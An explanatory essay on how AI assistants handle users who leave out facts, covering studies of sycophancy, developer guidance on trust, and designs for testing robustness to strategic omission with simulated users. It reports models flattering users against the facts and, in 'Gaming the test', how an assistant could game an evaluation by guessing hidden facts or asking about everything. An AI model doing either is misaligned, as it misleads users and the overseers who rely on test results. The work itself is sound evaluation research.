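The narrator's style did change the models' replies. In 6 to 20 per cent of replies to users who blamed themselves, models argued against blame that the facts supported, compared with at most 5 per cent for the other styles. One small model told an apologetic user who was in the wrong that they had done nothing wrong. Defensive users got more sympathy at the other person's expense. A separate model judged that the facts given so far did not warrant 72 per cent of the supportive remarks to defensive users, compared with 56 per cent of those to users who blamed themselves. A developer who tested only the final verdict would miss these differences in the replies that users read.

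Asking again can tilt the answer further towards the user. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It*, gave eight models 604 short stories about ambiguous behaviour and asked for explanations four times without adding any facts. They scored how far the explanations favoured the narrator, giving more weight to those stated with more certainty. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rose from 3.8 in the first reply to 17.7 in the fourth. The last request was for a clearer answer, which invites certainty, but models that received the same request without the earlier exchanges were less certain and less favourable to the narrator. If the tenant keeps asking why her landlord is being so unfair, a firmer fourth answer is not evidence that he is being unfair.

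### What if she wants support, or an advocate?

A user who describes a dispute may not be asking for a verdict. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister may want comfort, and a tenant whose landlord has a lawyer may want somebody on her side. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human to compare an AI system with depends on the role the system is playing. We expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, a neutral outsider and an assistant, and users often treat one system as all three.

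However, an assistant can comfort a user without taking their side on the facts. In the first of the three experiments, approval affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but warmer wording made no significant difference to either. An assistant can tell the tenant that being without £1,200 just after a move is hard, without agreeing that the landlord stole the money.

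An advocate has even more reason than a neutral adviser to learn the other side's case, because she will have to answer it. This is why lawyers test a client's story before relying on it. The tenant's letter to her landlord can be one-sided, but the estimate of her chances has to account for the landlord's case, and she should have that estimate before she decides whether to send the letter.

A better objection to making assistants more critical is that some users already blame themselves too much. The Californian tenant who left because of violence expects to lose her deposit and may think she deserves to. If an assistant always argued for the absent party, it would confirm her mistake. It should correct an account that is too harsh on the user as readily as one that is too kind, so it needs to look at the facts rather than always adjust by a fixed amount in the other party's favor.

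### Bringing in the other side

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to describe how the other party would probably respond. This works well in disputes over rental deposits, because landlords usually rely on a few familiar grounds for keeping the money. It works less well in a quarrel between friends, where an assistant that explains what the friend was thinking is inventing a second account. Hedged wording doesn't help much if the advice still assumes that one reading is right.

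The assistant can instead ask the user what the other person would say:

> You complained about the damp, and he has kept the £1,200. He may be retaliating, but I can't tell from what you've told me. If I asked him why he kept it, what would he say?

This keeps her two facts, marks his motive as unknown and gives her an easy way to mention the rent. Thinking about the other side can also reduce overconfidence. In Brenner and colleagues' experiment with jurors' votes, readers who had to judge the strength of the unseen arguments became much less biased towards the side they had read. But the tenant can report only what she knows and is willing to repeat, so she can't describe an invoice she has never seen.

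Hearing from the other person directly is better when possible. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone more accurately after getting that person's perspective, but not after trying to imagine it. The paper's system applies this to couples who have argued by text message. It replays the argument as a cartoon, with thought bubbles showing an AI model's guesses about what each partner was feeling. Each partner corrects the guesses about themselves, then edits the guesses about the other. Neither sees the other's changes until both have finished, so neither can adjust their account to fit. They then watch the edited cartoon together and look at cards that show where one partner misread the other.

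Ten couples tried it on real arguments. One woman had taken "let's cool down for a bit" to mean a long silence, and found out that her partner had wanted only a short pause. Participants reported more concern for their partner afterwards and more confidence that they understood them. But the study didn't test whether they understood each other better, and it had no comparison group, so an hour spent calmly rereading the messages might have helped as well.

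The editing also shows how unreliable guesses about feelings can be. The model had the full exchange of messages and a note from each partner, yet participants changed or rejected 35 per cent of its guesses about their own feelings. An ordinary assistant usually has much less information when a user asks what her partner was thinking. In the team's interviews before building the system, one woman complained that her partner had consulted an AI that knew only his side, and that this made their quarrel worse.

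A joint session needs two willing people, and it can be dangerous if one of them is violent or controlling. Zhang, He and colleagues excluded couples with a history of partner violence for this reason. An assistant shouldn't urge a user to contact someone she fears, or press her to sympathise with that person, for the sake of a balanced account. It can still ask about dates, messages and documents that bear on her decision.

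Most landlords won't join a chat with a former tenant, but they have often put their case in writing. Before the assistant helps a tenant reply to her former landlord, it can ask her to paste in his last message in full. She could still leave out an earlier message, so the assistant should also ask whether his message was a reply to something she sent.

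## How much suspicion is fair to the user?

An assistant that asks the tenant for her landlord's messages is checking her story, and she may notice. It will sometimes give her bad advice if it checks nothing, but demanding proof of every statement would treat someone who wants her deposit back like a suspect. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance for their models that is relevant to how much an assistant should check.

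### What developers tell their models

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists the defaults in the first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidance for its models, from 2024. They included assuming the best intentions, asking clarifying questions when necessary and expressing uncertainty. A later version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask questions where appropriate.

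OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the values is honesty, which includes being truthful about uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If a matter is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than silently decide. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

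Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The warning applies just as well to facts. If an assistant privately decides that the tenant owes rent and gives her a gloomier answer without explaining why, she can't correct it.

These are aims, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

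Under Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should by default treat a user as a relatively but not unconditionally trusted adult. Anthropic lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence as one of the mistakes an overcautious assistant makes. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the company suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some people make false claims to get help that an assistant would otherwise refuse, and a sufficiently dangerous request may call for refusal even if very few of the people sending it are lying.

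This exercise works well for the tenant's question. Of the 620 silent tenants in the earlier invented example, 140 owed rent. Accusing them all of hiding arrears would insult the other 480, and assuming they have all paid would mislead the 140. A neutral question works better for both groups, because the answers help to separate them. Of the 505 who then deny owing rent, about 470 are telling the truth, so an assistant that disbelieved every denial would be wrong 93 per cent of the time.

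### When to stop asking and recommend

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) deals with advice more directly, proposing draft text for documents like the Spec and the constitution. Under that text, an adviser should often ask clarifying questions, but should make a recommendation if the user wants one and has given enough context.

In one example, an executive at an AI company must divide computing power among several teams and is about to meet their leaders. In the model reply, the assistant first asks whether the executive could change the meeting or needs to decide now. The executive says there is no time for a longer process. The assistant then stops questioning it and recommends a larger share for the team working on AI safety, while admitting that its view rests partly on benefits to society.

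The researcher also put the example questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often produced a detailed analysis instead of recognising that they lacked the context for a useful one. The researcher suspected that details in a document attached to the executive's question had distracted them. But the examples are few, the researcher wrote the ideal replies, and the exercise took only a couple of days. Forethought calls the conclusions very tentative.

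The draft makes the bar for raising a new consideration depend on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be, which would work badly for omitted facts. A tenant who doesn't want to think about her arrears isn't receptive, but she needs to hear about them before she pays to bring a claim. Another of the draft's tests, whether the user would be grateful now or in hindsight, works better here because she would probably rather be annoyed by a question than lose £150.

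### Reasons to trust and reasons to check

Most omissions are innocent, so an adviser who treats a gap as a sign of dishonesty will usually be wrong. Suspicion is also likely to make people less open. Patients often withhold facts to avoid a lecture, and an accusing question sounds like the start of one. This is an inference from the reasons patients gave Levy and colleagues, not a measured effect. The effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. With the £500 offer, asking about rent would stop being worthwhile if the wording made about 12 per cent of tenants give up and get nothing.

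Adults are also entitled to keep things private and still get advice. If the tenant would rather not discuss her rent, the assistant can tell her how the answer depends on it and let her check in private.

One reason to check a user's account is that the user usually bears the harm of bad advice. If an assistant believes a tenant out of politeness and she loses her case, she, not the assistant, pays the fees. If she asks for a favourable rental history and the assistant writes one without checking, her next landlord may bear the harm instead.

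An adviser can respect someone's privacy without assuming that what she left out is harmless. It can also believe she is acting in good faith without taking her account as accurate, because she can be entirely honest and still be wrong about the date her tenancy ended.

### Doubting the account without doubting the person

Suppose the tenant has written that she paid all her rent, and then pastes in a list of deductions on which the landlord claims £900 for April. The assistant could reply:

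> You told me you'd paid everything, but your landlord says you owe £900 for April. Are you sure you're giving me the full story?

Or it could ask about the same discrepancy like this:

> The landlord's list has £900 owing for April, and you have April down as paid. A late transfer or a disagreement about the end date could explain that. What does your bank statement show for that month?

Both replies leave open whether the tenant owes April's rent. The first questions her honesty, so she can only defend herself or back down. It is also a poor question, because a tenant who is mistaken or lying can still say "yes, I'm sure". The second reply asks for evidence that could show either side is wrong. In the earlier invented example, about four in ten tenants in this position owed nothing, so an accusation would often be unfair as well as unhelpful.

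The second wording also makes a tenant who lied more likely to correct her account, because she can easily do so without admitting to the lie. An adviser isn't there to punish her, though some people will object that this wording lets her off too lightly.

Forethought similarly recommends that the adviser present biases as common to anyone in the user's position. In one example, the head of an AI company says its safety culture is better than its competitors'. In the suggested reply, the adviser grants that this may be true but points out that the belief is self-serving and hard to verify. That is a fair way to doubt a claim that suits the speaker. It would be less fair if the adviser said "anyone might have missed a payment" only to people it already distrusted.

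### What should raise the level of checking?

The rule for pregnancy tests, which weighs the likely harm of a wrong denial against the burden of checking, also works for an AI adviser. The adviser has more reason to check when a denial is more likely to be wrong, when a wrong denial would do more harm, or when checking is easier.

A withheld fact does more harm when the resulting loss is large or hard to reverse. After the tenant denies owing rent, there is still a 7 per cent chance that she does, and if so, refusing the £500 offer and claiming would leave her £450 worse off on average. Seven per cent of £450 is about £31, so asking to see the landlord's list is worthwhile only if she would go to that trouble to save £31. If the landlord would renew the offer after she found the mistake, she would stand to lose less and the assistant could check less.

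A motive to give a particular answer increases the chance that the answer is false, but it doesn't show that the user is lying. An assistant therefore has reason to want better evidence of a tenant's rental history when it will help her get a flat than when she only wants a private estimate of her chances, but it has no reason to be colder towards her.

Whether the user can decide to skip the check depends on who might suffer. The tenant can decide that finding the landlord's list isn't worth the bother, because the money at risk is hers. A parent who asks whether a feverish child can have more paracetamol can't accept the risk on the child's behalf in the same way. The assistant should ask when the child last had a dose, how much it was, and whether anyone else has given one. Even an honest parent could leave out a dose that the other parent gave an hour earlier.

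OpenAI's new Spec also covers people outside the conversation, which would include the next landlord. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the previous one, the company wants models to act with care towards people who appear in a piece of work and people who rely on it.

The table applies these considerations to four things the tenant might ask for.

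| Request | Who loses if she owed rent | Does a false "I paid" help her? | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to contact the deposit scheme | Nobody | No | None |
| A letter asking for a list of deductions | Nobody | No | None |
| Advice on refusing £500 and claiming | The tenant | No | Ask about rent, then ask for the landlord's list |
| A rental history for her next landlord | The next landlord | Yes | Ask for payment records, or attribute the claim to her |

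### Whose account gets doubted?

An assistant may suspect some groups more than others even if it knows nothing about who is writing. In the LexPilot experiment, nobody had anything to hide. But an assistant that took missing facts as a sign of evasion would have suspected the writers without legal training about twice as often as the law students, because the untrained writers didn't know which facts mattered.

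People writing in a second language may leave similar gaps. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. An assistant with no prejudice about a group may do something similar if it judges credibility by signs, such as vagueness, that are more common in that group. The same habit also makes it too trusting of people who write well, because it may not question a fluent, well-ordered account that is false.

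Even if arrears really are more common in some groups, taking that into account makes very little difference to whether the assistant should ask about rent. With the figures used for the £500 offer, including the time a question takes and the users it drives away, asking is worthwhile whenever between about 5 and 50 per cent of silent tenants owe rent. If the rate is 10 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in another, the assistant should ask both groups the same question, so it gains nothing by guessing which group the tenant belongs to.

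Group rates would still affect the assistant's overall confidence before the user replied. But the assistant can learn more about her rent account from a payment date than from a guess about her background, and she can correct the date if the assistant has misunderstood it.

The same question can be harder for some users to answer than for others. Someone who banks online can find a record of a payment in a minute, while someone who paid in cash may have only a few text messages. The assistant should therefore accept different kinds of evidence and give a conditional answer when there is none, rather than treat the lack of a bank statement as proof that the user didn't pay.

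### Facts the user mentioned last time

An assistant with a memory may know something the tenant hasn't mentioned this time. Suppose she asked it in March to help her write a message apologising for late rent, and in May she asks about her deposit without mentioning the late rent. The assistant already knows a decisive fact, or at least has a reason to look for one.

OpenAI added guidance on memory to the October version of the Spec. The model shouldn't use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience, KIberblick reports. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. In March, the tenant said her rent was late. She didn't say it stayed unpaid, so that would be a guess. If she had only asked about short-term loans, even the late rent would be a guess.

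In one of OpenAI's examples, described in the 日本時事新聞 report, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order without comment or to refuse outright. Because of the earlier request, the model should ask whether the user intends to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding, but it should not overrule the new request.

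The tenant's case is harder because she never asked the assistant to remind her about March. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases, and the sweets example may be one of them.

It is fairer for the assistant to be open about what it remembers and ask, "In March you asked me for help with a message about late rent. Did you manage to pay that month?" She can confirm or correct this without having to raise the subject herself. If the assistant lowered its estimate without telling her why, she would have no chance to say whether she has since paid the March rent. Asking "Did you owe any rent?" as though it knew nothing would test her honesty. If she asks how the assistant used her earlier conversations, OpenAI wants the model to answer fully and accurately.

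Using a remembered fact to advise a user is different from telling it to someone else. In OpenAI's example, a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant now wants a message to her colleagues, and the message must not reveal the pregnancy. By the same principle, an assistant helping a tenant write to her next landlord shouldn't mention that she paid March's rent late unless she agrees. But it also shouldn't write that she always paid on time. It can tell her that this claim conflicts with the late payment and leave it out.

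Sometimes the user isn't responsible for the gap. OpenAI explained in the 2025 version of the Spec that ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A tenant who disclosed her arrears at the start could then seem to have concealed them.

Mentioning a remembered fact can also be dangerous. Suppose the Californian tenant told the assistant months ago that she was leaving because of violence, and now asks only whether she will lose her deposit. That fact could decide the case in her favour, but the person she fears may be able to read her screen. Without mentioning what she said, the assistant can list several situations in which the law lets tenants leave early without owing later rent, including violence, and explain what notice each requires. This gives her the information she needs without revealing her earlier disclosure.

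## How can robustness to strategic omission be tested?

Testing whether an assistant copes with a user who hides something requires more than an ordinary exam. The test should measure whether the assistant finds the hidden fact, whether it lowers its confidence when it can't, and how it treats users who have nothing to hide.

### Building the test

The tester starts with cases whose outcome is known, such as deposit disputes that a court or deposit scheme has decided. The tester scores the assistant against the answer in the complete file.

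The tester then writes two versions of the tenant's account, one that mentions her unpaid rent and one that leaves it out. Someone who knows the law has to check that the shorter version leaves the outcome open. For LexPilot, legal experts removed leftover hints from the incomplete consultations. Zhang and colleagues also gave both versions the same number of turns, so a model couldn't recognise the incomplete one by its length.

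Next, the tester writes instructions for a simulated user who plays the tenant, specifying what she knows, what she wants and what would make her admit the debt. She might want a confident letter to forward to her landlord. She might dodge general questions, admit the debt when asked neutrally about rent, and deny it if the assistant has already explained that arrears would defeat her claim. Nobody knows which rule for admitting the debt is most realistic, so the tester should try several, including one where she never admits it. In that case, the assistant can do well only by giving conditional advice or lowering its confidence.

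A test of strategic omission needs a user who gains something from a wrong answer. In the withholding script that Luo and colleagues publish, the patient with vertigo plays down his vomiting out of embarrassment and leaves out how short the attack was because he thinks it irrelevant. He isn't after a particular diagnosis, so his omissions aren't strategic.

The test also needs a control user who sends the same opening message but has paid all her rent. The assistant can't tell her from the strategic user until it asks. Another tenant, who owes rent but answers every question truthfully, helps separate the effect of concealing unpaid rent from the effect of not mentioning it.

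| User | Owes rent? | First message | Reply to a question about rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | As in the case file | States whether she owes rent | Repeats what she said |
| Open | Yes | Doesn't mention rent | Tells the truth |
| Strategic | Yes | Doesn't mention rent | Follows her reveal rule |
| Control | No | Doesn't mention rent | Says truthfully that she paid |

### What to measure

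Accuracy is the share of cases in which the assistant predicts the outcome correctly. If the tester runs the same cases with the first three users, the loss splits into two parts:

accuracy lost to omission = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strategic)

= [accuracy(full) − accuracy(open)] + [accuracy(open) − accuracy(strategic)]

The first bracket is the assistant's loss from failing to ask a user who would have answered, or from using the answer badly. The second is the extra loss from concealment.

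share of decisive facts recovered = hidden decisive facts the user discloses ÷ all hidden decisive facts

rate of needless suspicion = control users the assistant accuses, disbelieves or asks for unjustified proof ÷ all control users

A neutral question about rent doesn't count as suspicion, but asking again after a clear "no" does. An assistant can also disbelieve a user without saying so. In the earlier invented example, a denial justified raising overall confidence from 66 to 76 per cent, so an assistant that stays at 66 has ignored the control user's answer. The tester needs many control users, because even if 100 conversations contain no accusations, the true accusation rate could still be about 3 per cent.

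One number can sum up calibration across bands of stated confidence:

calibration error = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

A second measure counts only the most dangerous mistakes, where *t* is a chosen threshold:

confident error rate = wrong answers with confidence of at least *t* ÷ all answers

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to 500 medical exam questions, with a threshold of 80 per cent. One test replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5 made confident errors on 19 per cent of the questions, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o. A model can abstain less often but express more doubt, and a test that counted only abstentions would miss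 this.

This invented example shows why accuracy isn't enough. A hundred tenants tell two assistants everything, then start again and don't mention rent. As before, about 23 of the hundred owe rent, and 80 per cent of tenants without arrears win, compared with 20 per cent of those with arrears. Neither assistant asks questions. With full accounts, both predict that tenants with arrears will lose and the others will win, and each is right 80 times. With partial accounts, both predict that everyone will win, and each is right 66 times.

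Assistant A always states 80 per cent confidence. Assistant B states 80 per cent when it has heard about the rent and 66 per cent when it hasn't.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full accounts | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, partial accounts | 66% | 66% |
| Calibration error, full accounts | 0 points | 0 points |
| Calibration error, partial accounts | 14 points | 0 points |
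| Errors with at least 75% confidence, partial accounts | 34% | 0% |

The difference can cost the tenants money. Suppose their landlords offer £600 to settle. With the claim values and costs assumed earlier, a claim looks worth £650 using Assistant A's figure, so tenants who rely on that figure refuse. A claim is worth only about £514 on average, so they lose an average of about £85 each by refusing.

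The tester should score calibration separately for full and partial accounts. An assistant that told everyone "73 per cent" would have no calibration error across all 200 accounts, but its estimate would be 7 percentage points too low for the full ones and 7 too high for the partial ones.

The mix of users also affects the result. If the tester made half of the silent tenants owe rent, only 50 per cent would win, and Assistant B would look 16 points overconfident even though its figure is right for the tenants it normally advises. The tester should weight the results by the best estimate of the real mix, or report them for several mixes.

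It is also worth recording the assistant's confidence after every turn. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) points out that earlier work on calibration mostly concerns single questions. The tester can ask for the confidence level in a copy of the conversation, so that the request doesn't make the assistant more careful in the original.

### Why deleting facts at random is not enough

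Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe strategic withholding as a missing-data problem "with a twist", because what people leave out depends on how the decision-maker will treat the gap. Deleting facts at random would be easier than simulating a tenant who withholds them strategically, but it would not capture this dependence.

Deleting facts at random is a poor test of robustness to strategic omission, because an assistant can do well on it by assuming that users who leave out a fact are like the average user. Suppose 20 per cent of tenants owe rent, and that they win 20 per cent of their cases while other tenants win 80 per cent. If the tester deletes the line about rent from half of the accounts at random, 20 per cent of the silent tenants still owe rent, so 68 per cent of the silent tenants win. An assistant that assumes the average predicts 68 per cent and is perfectly calibrated. But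 if every tenant who owes rent hides it and every other tenant says she has paid, all the silent tenants owe rent and only 20 per cent of them win. The same assistant still predicts 68 per cent, so it is 48 points overconfident.

A tester can measure how much an assistant rewards omission. For each case, the tester writes several truthful accounts, such as a complete one, one without the rent and one without the notice. Each goes to a fresh copy of the assistant, and the simulated user picks whichever gets her the most useful reply:

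gain from hiding = value to her of the best incomplete account − value to her of the complete account

If the user can gain by withholding a fact, the assistant gives her a reason to hide it. The tester should repeat the test whenever the assistant changes, because the best fact to hide may change too. The tester should measure gain by what the user wants. She may gain from a letter that is wrongly favourable, but she doesn't gain from an inflated estimate of her chances.

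The closest published test of stated confidence under omission varies how much information the model receives. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1 and 100 per cent of each of 583 medical cases, in six steps. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the models received more. The paper compared 27 ways of measuring confidence. Asking GPT-4.1 to state its confidence as a number worked well by the paper's standard, since its average confidence correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (0.98 to 0.99).

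But a high correlation doesn't establish good calibration. If confidence rose steadily from 80 to 95 per cent while accuracy rose steadily from 20 to 70 per cent, the two would still correlate perfectly. The test also doesn't cover strategic omission, because nobody in it chose what to hide.

Ren and colleagues also developed a method that looks up the symptoms expected for a diagnosis and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the method gives appendicitis a confidence of only 30 out of 100 because other important symptoms are missing. An assistant could do the same with a list of the usual grounds for keeping a deposit.

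Tahermazandarani and colleagues warned models that information might be missing. Under the strongest warning, GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 90.9 to 89.5 per cent, which they treat as a failure to respond to uncertainty. However, they hadn't removed anything from the questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall. Although GPT-4o was already overconfident, the warning was therefore no reason for it to become less confident.

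No published test seems to measure a model's stated confidence when the user has a reason to hide facts. MedDialBench and LexPilot include users who hold facts back but don't measure stated confidence, and the two confidence tests don't include such users.

### Can simulated users be trusted?

A test with a simulated user depends on that user following its script. Luo and colleagues tried four models in the role of a very difficult patient, using two pilot cases and a list of nine scripted behaviours, such as hiding night sweats at first and admitting to a lump in the neck when questioned. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. GPT-5.1 came across as slightly reserved but cooperative. If GPT-5.1 had played the patient in the main test, the models playing doctor would probably have looked more robust than they were.

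Two cases are a small sample, but the later evidence is reassuring. Another model checked 100 conversations from the main test, 70 of which had scripts that called for difficulties, and found that Claude had shown every scripted difficulty in 66 of those 70. This shows that Claude usually followed the script, but how realistic the simulated patient is still depends on how realistic the script is.

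Zhang and colleagues tested their simulated client in 72 cases. When legal experts asked directly for a fact it had been given, it answered correctly and fully 94 per cent of the time. It revealed hidden facts 6 per cent of the time when they only mentioned the relevant legal topic. When they deleted the fact from its information and asked again, it replied that it didn't know in 93 per cent of cases.

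They also tried two less cooperative clients. One answers the first relevant question vaguely and gives the fact only if the model follows up. The other gives an incomplete or mistaken answer, then corrects it in the next turn without being asked. The table shows agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No questions | Cooperative client | Delaying client | Self-correcting client |
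|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.402 | 0.388 |

These declines are large compared with what the models gained by asking questions, though Zhang and colleagues call them limited. The delaying client removed between 36 and 63 per cent of that gain, and the self-correcting client between 56 and 86 per cent. The exact shares are uncertain because the gains were small and scores varied a little between runs. Both clients are also easier to handle than a strategic one, since neither has a motive to withhold the truth and both reveal it within a turn or two.

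A realistic simulated tenant might be frank about the carpets but evasive about the rent. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 377 synthetic psychiatric intake interviews in which a patient's honesty can vary by topic. The model playing the interviewer keeps a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and starts probing when the score passes a threshold.

The score correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of the same excerpts (0.29, which could be chance). It was much better at separating excerpts the experts considered reliable from the rest, scoring 0.945 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Neither figure measures how often an honest patient gets probed, which depends on the threshold.

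The system's caution seems to have led it to misclassify healthy patients. It recognised only 41 per cent of them as healthy, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues defend as a safe choice for screening. Their simulated patients become vaguer and contradict themselves more under stress, so a model trained on these interviews might learn to treat nervousness as a sign of lying.

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient whose openness depends on trust. Each hidden fact has a required level of trust and a condition the clinician must meet. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when they are dismissive. The model that writes the patient's replies doesn't receive a fact until both requirements are met, so it can't reveal the fact early.

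This design would suit the tenant, but a model that doesn't know about the arrears might invent a payment when asked about April, so it needs instructions for evading the question. The system is still in development, and Mohta and colleagues report no results. The system also assumes that kindness makes people open up, so it can't be used to test whether that is true.

Comparisons with people suggest that simulated users disclose information too readily. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start, which made the customer service agent succeed more often than it did with people. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to human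 users, while people compared with other people scored about 93. A simulated tenant with these habits would mention the arrears before the assistant had done anything to elicit that information.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Testers should therefore use more than one simulator, and shouldn't compare scores from tests with different simulators.

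Checks on user simulators can miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, made ten faulty versions of a simulator, including one in which the user stated all her requirements at the start. They tested whether four existing sets of checks scored the faulty versions lower. The best sets caught six of the ten faults, and one adapted from the work of Zhou, Sun and colleagues caught none. A new set caught all ten, but its designers already knew which faults the others had missed.

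None of the four existing test sets detected a simulated user favouring one agent. Such favouritism could matter when the simulated user and the assistant come from the same company, as when Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient for Claude Opus 4.6. That case shows no sign of favouritism, since Claude Opus 4.6 did worst of the five models when patients both withheld and invented facts.

A tester can apply the method by creating a simulated tenant who mentions her arrears in the first message instead of withholding them. If a realism check doesn't score her lower than a tenant who withholds them, it isn't useful for this test.

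### Gaming the test

An assistant could appear to recover hidden facts by guessing them. If it told every tenant who didn't mention unpaid rent that she probably owed some, it would be right about all the strategic users. The tester can avoid rewarding such guesses by counting only facts the user states herself. Some tenants with the same opening message should be hiding something else, such as a cigarette burn or a missed notice period, so that an assistant trained on the test can't learn to assume unpaid rent.

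An adviser can also game the test by asking about everything. To discourage this, the simulated user should be able to leave, as a person would. If each question has a 2 per cent chance of making her leave, about 8 per cent of users will leave within four questions and 55 per cent within forty. The tester should include these users in the results, scored by what they end up with.

An assistant may also score well because the model judging it misses some failures. Luo and colleagues tested three models as judges on 15 conversations that people had already labelled. All three correctly identified whether a diagnosis was right. When asked whether false or withheld information had caused a wrong diagnosis, Qwen3-Max matched the human labels every time, Gemini 3 Pro 80 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 detected errors caused by withholding but missed those caused by fabrication.

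Qwen3-Max's perfect record as a judge may overstate its reliability, since the researchers revised its instructions seven times. Its agreement with Gemini 3 Pro was 0.88 on whether diagnoses were right but only 0.47 on whether the patient had misled the doctor, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of the measures for the tenant can be scored automatically. The outcome is in the case file, the assistant states its confidence as a number, and a program that controls the hidden fact can record when the user receives permission to disclose it. Needless suspicion is harder to count automatically, so people should read at least a sample of the conversations.

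### What only people can show

A simulator can't show how often tenants lie about rent, because its designer decides that. It also can't show whether neutral wording leads more tenants to admit the truth, how many quit the conversation when asked about it, or whether they act on conditional advice.

Researchers could study these questions by paying volunteers to play tenants. Each volunteer would draw a card saying that she owes £900 or that her rent is paid, and would earn more if the assistant wrote her a confident letter. Like the laboratory game in which players could leave bad numbers blank, this creates a motive to hide the debt without exposing anyone's private affairs. Researchers could assign different wordings at random, then set the simulated tenant's admission rates to match the volunteers'. But admitting to a debt printed on a card isn't embarrassing, so volunteers may do it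 more readily than real tenants would.

Real disputes would give better evidence. With the tenants' consent, researchers could compare what they told the assistant with the rent account and the eventual decision. This would supply the missing data on how often tenants leave facts out and show whether the assistant's overall confidence was calibrated. But tenants who expect a check may be more candid, and if researchers ask for consent only afterwards, those who hid something are the most likely to refuse.

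Testing whether an assistant suspects some groups more than others also requires real participants. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An assistant could therefore treat simulated tenants fairly and still doubt real tenants who write in these varieties.
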